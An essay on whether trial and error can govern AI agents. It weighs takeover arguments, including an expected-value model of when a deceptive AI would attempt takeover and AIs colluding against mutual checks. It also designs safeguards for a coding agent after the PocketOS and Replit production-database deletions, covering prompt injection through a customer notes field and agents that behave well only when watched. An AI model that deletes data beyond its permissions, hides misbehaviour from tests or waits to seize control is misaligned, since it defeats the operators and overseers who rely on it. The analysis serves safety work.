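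Kapoor and Narayanan's version of resilience includes preparing before harm occurs, through early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. After courts and officials lifted the restrictions, encryption made online banking and shopping possible. They also concede that the move to advanced AI won't be smooth by default and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

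AI companies make a related case for releasing their models gradually. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that gradual release lets people learn what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) adds that the company learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, when it still expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden step. According to a passage reproduced in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and expects to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

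Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this position inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The update that made ChatGPT flatter users gives some support to both sides, since OpenAI withdrew it within days but had already released it to the public.

### The case against

Bostrom considers trial and error unworkable for existential risks because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". Wildavsky had accepted something close to this ten years before his book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". The principle is therefore less controversial than its application to AI.

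Average net benefit is a poor guide when a single loss is irreversible. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on each round and has a 90 percent chance of doubling it. Each round multiplies the stake by 1.8 on average, so ten rounds multiply it by about 357. But the gambler has only a 35 percent chance ($0.9^{10}$) of having anything left after those ten rounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this idea, known as gambler's ruin, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

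Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Commenters quote the book and its online supplement at length under a critical review, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before AI is able to kill everyone or resist correction from the time after. They argue that people can learn only from failures in the earlier period, when an AI has no realistic chance of taking over and so has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. The supplement compares this to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would be a safe dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away.

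A simple model makes the argument more precise. Suppose an AI would gain $G$ from a successful takeover, would lose $L$ from a failed attempt, and would succeed with probability $p$. If it cares about nothing else, it tries when

$$pG>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With $G=1$ and $L=9$, it waits until its chance of success is above 90 percent. In every test below that level, it behaves exactly like a harmless AI, so running more of those tests does not help tell the two apart.

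Boaz Barak (2025), who works at OpenAI and wrote the critical review, doubts that real systems would hide their aims so well. He expects AI to do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager. A model with hidden aims would have to conceal them perfectly throughout, while making mistakes at everything else. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving itself away at each opportunity, its chance of getting through 10,000 opportunities without a slip would be about 1 in 22,000. Barak thinks that if disaster came anyway, people would have had "many shots and missed them all".

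A commenter on the review described a case in which slips would stop too early. AIs with hidden aims might become able to avoid detection reliably at a level of capability far below the level at which they could take over. Researchers could then study such AIs only before they reached the lower level, but their safety methods would have to keep working up to the higher one. If AIs become able to take over before they can reliably avoid detection, Barak's warnings should still be arriving when takeover becomes possible. Nobody has measured either level. Jakub Kraus also wrote in Lawfare in December 2025 that the book's thesis depends on open questions, including what will happen before the first superhuman system.

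Uncertainty leads the two sides to opposite policies. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from MIRI, the research institute that Soares runs, argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, companies should wait until they know how to avoid it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (an AI causing disaster by acting against its makers' intent) a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research may be able to settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth until further measurements resolved the matter. But companies that learn by building more capable AI may increase the risk they are trying to measure, whereas astronomers could wait for more measurements without making a collision more likely.

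### Whether people can recover

After the 2003 blackout, engineers restored power and investigators had months to study the records. Everyday errors by AI agents are often easier to reverse and investigate than a blackout, since a company can restore a database from a backup and read a log of each command. In tests of AIR, however, an agent could not undo most kinds of coding incident. Recovery and investigation would clearly be harder than after a blackout if agents caused a catastrophe that killed the people who would investigate it or left them unable to intervene.

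The common reply that developers can correct software everywhere at once holds only if a failure leaves the means of correction intact. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the Viking 1 lander, which could receive software updates on Mars. On November 11, 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody ever regained contact. A capable AI might disable the means of correction on purpose. Developers also can't correct copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

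Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer, which is to put the main defences outside the model. Email filters, secure operating systems and checks on orders for synthetic DNA don't depend on the AI behaving well. They would limit the damage from many failures, and defenders can use AI to strengthen them. It is much less certain how well they would work against an AI far more capable than the people running them.

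### Known physics

Grid engineers can calculate what will happen if a line fails for the first time, because the same equations apply to every line. Developers have no comparable equations for predicting what an AI agent will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky argues that even good equations may not be enough for a first attempt. In 1993, NASA lost contact with the \$813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded. NASA understood the physics, but no test on Earth could have fully reproduced those conditions.

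Barak replies that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either. It has tens of millions of lines of code, and people still discover serious security flaws in it, yet they can use and shape it. This is a good answer for everyday agent errors, which engineers can also find and fix one at a time. It is weaker for catastrophes, since people could keep fixing Windows only because no flaw in it was fatal to everyone.

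Barak also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft without counting the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned. Some of Yudkowsky's other critics think the dispute is over how much of what researchers learn from weaker AIs will carry over to stronger ones. The Mars Observer shows that lessons from tests can fail to carry over, but not how often this happens.

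### Change between incidents

A rule based on an incident is most useful if the next controller resembles the last one. The laws of power flow don't change, but the equipment does, and data centres show that it can change faster than the rules. AI agents change even faster. Barak cites a graph from the research group METR in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete roughly quadruples each year. At that rate, it grows about 32-fold in 30 months, which is how long PJM's ride-through rule will have taken if FERC accepts the proposed dates. If an incident in a one-hour task led to a rule for AI agents on that schedule, agents would be doing tasks of about 32 hours by the time the rule took effect.

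Companies can act much faster than that, as Replit did. They can also run each new model through old incidents before releasing it. This is a workable remedy for everyday errors, provided somebody pays for the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a superintelligence, or the successors it builds, may work differently inside from any AI people have studied. Applying the old lessons would then require a theory of how AI minds change, and nobody could test that theory safely. Barak hopes AI development can avoid one great leap by proceeding in many small steps, each informed by the previous model.

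Small steps help only if people have time to learn between them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in consequential work, and acknowledge that regulation would be harder if adoption were too rapid for regulators to intervene in time. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. If the critics are right, robots like the one sent for paperclips may reach important jobs before anyone has finished studying their mistakes in minor ones.

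### Copies that share a flaw

Inverters and data centres disconnected from the grid together because many of them had similar settings. AI agents are probably more exposed to this problem, since thousands of them may run the same model. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, there will be about one a day, and the chance of more than ten on the same day is about one in 100 million. If all the errors come from one flaw with one trigger, all 1,000 agents will fail together about once every 1,000 days, with no errors on the other days. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second there are no small failures to learn from before the large one.

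Narayanan and Kapoor compare the danger to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. This is partly why they want competition among models. Wildavsky's case for backup systems also requires the backups to be independent, as Short noted, since a backup with the same flaw as the main system fails at the same time.

However, identical copies are easier to repair. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in about a day, whereas airlines took years to replace TCAS version 7.0. Investigating one error can therefore lead to a fix that protects every copy, so agents are better placed than the grid to deal with errors that don't happen in every copy at once. For errors that do, it might help to run several different AIs that check one another. Yudkowsky replies that highly capable AIs could negotiate with one another instead, and that if the arrangement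 failed there would still be no second attempt.

### Agents that respond to the rule

A dispatch program moves to the next cheapest option when a constraint blocks the first, but it cannot distinguish a test from normal operation. People and companies can respond more cleverly, for instance by using up the margin that a safety rule creates. AI agents can too, like the one that got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. It didn't need a hostile aim to do this, because people want a capable agent to find ways around obstacles.

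The worse case is an AI that obeys the rules only when it recognises that people are checking for violations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as "a mere engineering problem". Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AIs to detect deception, and add defences outside the model. Unlike a relay, an agent can also apply the purpose of a rule to a case that the rule's writers did not foresee. This may make agents easier to govern than conventional software in everyday work.

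Repeatedly correcting failures can make the remaining ones harder to detect, though. One commenter on Barak's review wanted companies to show, before building more capable models, that current ones almost never lie in their reasoning or delete whole codebases. Another warned that researchers who try to drive such rates to zero may mistake a falling rate for progress. Training a model until it stops failing a particular test may remove the cause of the failure, or may only teach the model to pass that test. The grid has no close equivalent, because cutting down a tree doesn't make the remaining trees harder for inspectors to find.

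### Everyday errors and catastrophes

Trial and error is a reasonable way to deal with most everyday errors of AI agents, such as deleted files and broken code. People survive these errors, they happen often enough to study, and the developer can repair every copy it controls. But investigators need to hear about the failures, because when a small one goes unreported, only its victims can learn from it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that Europe's reporting duty has important limits, and illustrates the risk of underreporting with the RubyGems incident of May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal that June.

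Trial and error cannot be the main safeguard against catastrophic errors, even if Barak is right that smaller failures will come first. Investigators had given warnings before both the 2003 blackout and the data-centre loss of July 2026, but no binding rule followed in time. The grid recovered despite those delays because engineers were still there to restore it. Barak acknowledges that people might "explain away" AI failures in the same way, and another commenter complained that developers already patch them one at a time without fixing the underlying problem.

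OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its *AI progress and recommendations* treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and suggests that empirical research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI comes closer to improving itself. Small failures would then be evidence for limits that take effect before a catastrophe. For that to work, someone has to decide beforehand which failures would justify a delay, and have the authority to impose it on a company that wants to continue.

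## Writing constraints for AI agents before they fail

In April 2026, nine months after Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had encountered mismatched credentials in the staging environment, where developers test changes. It then used an access key with broad permissions to send a single command to Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's data. The command deleted the live data and the backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage, and ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's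 chief executive helped restore the data.

PocketOS already had a rule against this, but like Lemkin's code freeze, it existed only as text. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for one.

A company can look for such gaps before its own agent does damage. Suppose it gives a coding agent write access to its production database, the live one its customers depend on. Engineers can use several methods to write the agent's constraints in advance, each with a different weakness.

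### Working back from the losses

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from unacceptable outcomes and works back to constraints that would prevent them. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even if none has failed. Much of the PocketOS accident fits that description. The access key worked, Railway's interface carried out the command it received, and the backups were where the design put them, on the same storage volume as the live data.

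Analysts begin by naming the losses. For the database, the company might permanently lose customers' records, its service might stop for hours, or outsiders might obtain the records. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the agent is connected to the live database while carrying out a task meant for the test database.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. An engineer gives the agent tasks and approvals. The agent sends commands to the database and the hosting provider, which return results and error messages. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of what it controls, and accidents often occur when that model is wrong (Thomas, 2013). Results from a test database and a live one can look identical, so the agent needs other feedback to tell them apart.

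The analysts then go through the actions. For each one they work out when it would be unsafe to take it, to leave it out, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. In training slides from Japan's IPA, a computer running a chemical reactor acts unsafely if it closes the water valve while the catalyst is flowing. Closing the valve is harmless at other times, so the entry has to include the circumstances. For two of the database agent's actions, the results might look like this:

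| | Delete expired records | Back up the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | The company keeps personal data that it has a duty to erase | The agent changes the database with no recent copy to return to |
| Done | The agent deletes live records during a task meant for the test database | A copy of damaged data overwrites the last good backup |
| Done at the wrong time | Deletion starts before the backup has finished | The backup runs after a risky change instead of before it |
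| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent deletes customers but not their bookings, so the records no longer match | The agent stops partway and reports a complete backup |

Every entry in that column could make the company lose its data, even "make a backup", which few people would list as a dangerous command.

In the last step, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the test credentials might fail, and the agent might try another key that happens to open the live database. The analysts can then write a constraint that before the agent deletes anything, a separate program must confirm which database it is connected to. For the backups, the constraint might be that no copy may overwrite one less than 30 days old.

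The best comparison of STPA with older methods is a small experiment, reported in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016). In it, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA, fault tree analysis, and failure mode and effects analysis to find safety requirements for software. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while failure mode and effects analysis considers how each part might fail. STPA was the most effective of the three and took the longest. The experiment measured the requirements that students wrote, not accidents prevented, and the researchers wanted to repeat it with professionals.

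Researchers had begun applying STPA to AI by 2024, and several more papers have followed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to software that contains machine learning. If no existing controller can enforce a constraint, the designers add a new controller and repeat the analysis with it included. STPA takes a lot of expert labour, so companies mainly use it for systems such as aircraft. To reduce that labour, the paper proposes using language models as assistants.

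*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses a much larger hazard, people losing control of an advanced AI. One of its constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. This constraint is easy to write because it reverses the hazard, but checking it requires measuring those capabilities first. The paper also uses "if-then" constraints, which specify how the system must respond once it is in a hazardous state. One for the database, which would be much easier to check, could be that if the agent deletes live records without confirmation, the database cuts off the agent's write access and alerts an engineer.

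An analysis can also produce constraints that nothing enforces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by combining STPA with information flow control, which restricts where data may go and what it may influence. Whatever an agent reads through a tool usually enters the model's context and can affect everything the agent does afterwards. A customer could type "delete all bookings" into a notes field, and the agent might treat it as an instruction. An information-flow rule could block deletions once the agent has read text from customers, unless an engineer approves them. The paper presents its approach as a vision, so its practical value is still uncertain. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps with safety analysis. It derives 29 principles and ties each to a specific place in the code that enforces it, whereas PocketOS's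 written ban had no such code to enforce it.

STPA depends on the diagram being complete. If the analysts draw the agent and the database but leave out the hosting provider, they will never consider the command that wiped PocketOS. They also have to imagine the circumstances for every entry. Analyzing an agent with 30 kinds of action takes 120 entries, and each may have several circumstances.

### One rule for every way of losing data

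Instead of analysing every action separately, the company could adopt a rule modelled on the N-1 criterion: no single action, and no single failed check, may make data unrecoverable. A check deletes nothing when it fails, so the failure matters only if the agent then does something that the check should have stopped. The strict version therefore tests every action with each check switched off in turn. If $S(a,k)$ is the number of usable copies of the data left after the agent takes action $a$ while check $k$ is not working, the rule is

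$$S(a,k)\ge 1\qquad\text{for every action }a\text{ and every check }k.$$

Forty kinds of action and six checks make 240 cases, which a program could run every night on a copy of the system.

PocketOS would have failed this test even if every check had worked. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's complaint that one call to Railway could delete a volume and the backups on it without confirmation. A reviewer could have found this out from Railway's documentation and the location of the backups, without knowing anything about the model.

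A list of banned commands might include those that delete a database table or remove every row. It would probably have missed the command from PocketOS's agent, which went to the hosting provider instead of the database. An agent could also evade such a list by overwriting every row with blanks, deleting the key that decrypts the data, or writing a script that does the damage overnight. The class-wide rule covers all of these because it concerns what is left afterwards, whichever command the agent used.

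Complying mostly means keeping a backup in a separate account that the agent has no key to. Two copies count as one if the same key can delete both. Storage need not be expensive. A month of full daily copies of a 2-terabyte database takes 60 terabytes, but if only 1 percent of the data changes each day, one full copy and 30 days of changes take 2.6 terabytes. The delay may be a bigger problem. If a backup takes 20 minutes and the agent must wait for one before each of six risky changes a day, it loses two hours daily. Somebody also has to restore the data regularly to confirm that the backups work.

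The company also has to define "unrecoverable". Even with hourly backups, a deletion can destroy up to an hour of bookings, and the company has to decide whether that loss is acceptable. It also has a duty to erase some data permanently at some point. A separate program outside the agent's control could do that after a fixed delay.

A sequence of actions can defeat the rule if engineers test it only once. Suppose the agent switches off the backups, which destroys nothing by itself. A month later the last copy expires, and one deletion is then enough to lose everything. Engineers can prevent this by repeating the test on the system's current state and suspending the agent's write access until the backups work again, much as grid operators must restore a secure state after losing a line.

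The rule doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent can post the customer list online and leave every copy intact. The company therefore needs a second rule for confidentiality, and others for any kind of harm that neither rule covers. The PocketOS accident is also a single case, examined in hindsight. It shows what the rule would catch, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many accidents the rule would prevent.

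### Allowing only listed actions

The company could also list what the agent may do and refuse everything else, as Yudkowsky suggested for more powerful AI. The agent might be allowed to read a copy of the live data, change the test database freely, and write proposed changes to the live database into a file. After an engineer approves a proposal, a separate program applies it. Unlike a list of bans, this also blocks harmful actions that nobody has thought of.

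Access keys can enforce the list. If every key the agent can reach opens only the test database, a command to delete live data will fail whatever the agent has planned. Those keys include any that developers have left in files the agent can read. At PocketOS, broad permissions let the agent get from the staging environment to production.

Where the agent must be able to act on live data, the company can make the steps reversible. A delete command could hide the records for two weeks before another program removes them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes similar advice for its models, which should minimise irreversible actions, favour reversible ones and keep their actions in proportion to the task. But the model has to balance this advice against finishing quickly, so it isn't a constraint. In the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, users can explicitly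 override the advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted that OpenAI had given the advice a lower rank, but also reported an AI model's view that the change made no practical difference.

One broad entry can make the rest of the list useless. For example, an agent that may run any script it writes can do almost anything its keys allow. But if the list is very narrow, engineers have to approve too many requests. An engineer who gets 100 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, will see a harmful one every ten working days on average, and by then may be approving requests out of habit.

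Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each action an agent proposes. In one example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of development in a code project. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The classifier should block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. It should do so whether the agent misunderstood the user or was pursuing its own aim. Because a classifier can make mistakes, it suits actions whose consequences a company could survive. A company can better protect its only backup by not giving the agent the key to it.

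### Making the agent fail on purpose

Engineers can find missing constraints faster by creating the conditions for an accident than by waiting for rare accidents to happen. They can build a replica of the database and fill it with invented customers. Then they might break the test credentials, leave a key with broad permissions in a file, hide an instruction in a customer's notes, or make the backup program fail silently.

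Suppose the first two conditions occur together in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions, and the agent then misuses the key one time in 20. The failure would occur on average once in 200,000 ordinary sessions, and engineers would need to run about 600,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If they set up the two conditions deliberately, they would need 59 sessions for the same chance.

To find failures in a replica, engineers need to know which conditions to create. Engineers who have never considered that backups might share a volume with the live data may build a replica without that flaw, and the agent will pass the test. Incidents at other companies are a good source of conditions to test. AIR and AutoSpec could turn the failures in a replica into rules, since neither requires real damage.

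Training an agent on the tests used to evaluate it can make those tests less informative. Anthropic found that one kind of training made its models misbehave less often in tests of agents but did not improve their results on separate automated audits. The company considered such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Engineers should therefore keep some of their planted accidents out of training and use them only for the final check.

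An agent might also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a replica. The October 2026 Model Spec instructs OpenAI's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task shows signs of being a simulation. This should make tests more realistic if the models follow the instruction, but whether they do is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish.

After the simulations, the company can release the agent in stages. It might start with read-only access, then allow changes to the data of 1 percent of customers, and expand access further only if little goes wrong. At each stage, engineers should record near misses, which proved useful in aviation. Suppose two independent checks each miss one harmful command in 50. Of 500 harmful commands, about ten will get past the first check, but the chance that any gets past both is only about 18 percent. Engineers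 would probably have about ten near misses to study before the first accident. If both checks have the same flaw, a command that gets past one because of it will get past the other too, so there may be no near misses before an accident.

Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a near miss and make sure the system logs it. Anthropic adapted the example of the deleted branches from its internal incident log. Without such a log, the company might have treated the event as an isolated problem for one user.

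### Judgement where the rules run out

An engineer tells the database agent to clear out old bookings before Friday's audit. Every constraint allows the deletion, because the bookings have expired, a good backup exists, and deleting expired records is a permitted action. But the auditors may want to see those bookings, so a sensible employee would check first.

Developers cannot write a rule for every case like this, so they also try to train models to use judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. The revised Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It keeps a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and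 users. It also keeps firm limits that neither developers nor users can remove.

Mowshowitz describes a new passage on people who might regret a request if they thought about it longer. The model should point out what they may have overlooked, but must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as their decision. The database agent should therefore mention the audit and wait for an answer, rather than silently deleting the bookings or silently deciding to keep them.

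Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and compares Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. It warns that a model may learn the wrong lesson from following a rule even where the rule makes no sense. For example, if Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

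Some evidence supports explaining the reasons for a constraint. Anthropic's researchers found that showing a model examples of good behaviour was often not enough, and that teaching it to explain why some actions were better than others worked better. The company was testing its own models, and the results concern behaviour in general, not databases.

The main objection is that judgement is harder to check than a rule. If a rule forbids deletion without a backup less than an hour old, any two people who read the log will agree on whether the agent broke the rule, but they could easily disagree on whether it acted with care. Askell and colleagues concede that judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and they recommend clear rules when errors are severe enough. By that standard, the agent's ability to destroy the last copy of the data calls for a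 rule, while judgement is better suited to the audit.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Spec, using 596 short prompts that cover 225 specific points. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, with 6 or more counting as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent, which leaves nearly 80 failures. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight prompts by importance. The test also leaves out agents and adversarial prompts, which OpenAI says it measures internally or plans to add, so it provides little information about how a model would treat a live database.

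Good examples could make principles easier to check. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The model would learn very little about the audit from an example in which it declines to wipe a company's database.

Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* objects that Claude gets a professional's discretion without a professional's accountability. A bad doctor can lose a licence, but there is no equivalent for a model. This criticism of the comparison is fair, though a company can partly answer it by making a named person accountable for what the agent may do, and by not giving the agent discretion over anything the company could not recover from. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany says that publishing the principles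 in itself improves accountability, because outsiders can hold Anthropic to the document's concrete considerations even where it contains no clear-cut rule.

### What to write down with each rule

Every rule, however the company arrived at it, will eventually face conditions that its writers didn't expect. A short record makes it easier to notice when that has happened. For the database agent, one might read:

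| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent may write to the live database only if a backup less than an hour old exists in an account it cannot reach |
| Reason | One wrong command could otherwise destroy every copy of customers' bookings |
| Assumptions | Engineers can restore the backup within two hours; no key the agent can read opens the backup account; the company can tolerate losing an hour of bookings |
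| Owner | The head of database operations |
| Review | Every six months, and whenever the company changes its hosting provider, its backup software or the model that runs the agent |

STPA provides the reason for each rule automatically. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that engineers can trace each requirement back to a hazard and a loss. A later reviewer can then tell a rule that has become pointless from one that only looks like paperwork. The agent can use the reason too, for example to recognise that an empty backup doesn't satisfy the rule, even if it is only ten minutes old.

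The assumptions behind a rule can go out of date even when nobody changes the rule. Ontario Hydro's relay setting at Beck became dangerous as flows grew, and a written note of the highest expected flow would have given someone a figure to check against actual flows. The database company can test its own assumptions by timing a restore every month and searching the agent's files for keys.

Large AI companies are vague about who owns their rules. At OpenAI, anyone can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic's document doesn't name who is in charge of changing it or who must approve changes. Standards may develop, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent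 guidance on how to write such documents. A group can be right for approving a statement of values, but a rule about backups should have one person responsible for knowing whether its assumptions still hold.

Reviewing sixty rules twice a year, at an hour per review, would take 120 hours a year, and busy owners will be tempted to skip some. The company therefore has to decide what happens when a review date is missed. If it lets the rule lapse, it loses a protection through neglect. Suspending the agent's write access instead keeps the data safe, and the engineers who need the agent will soon ask the owner to do the review.
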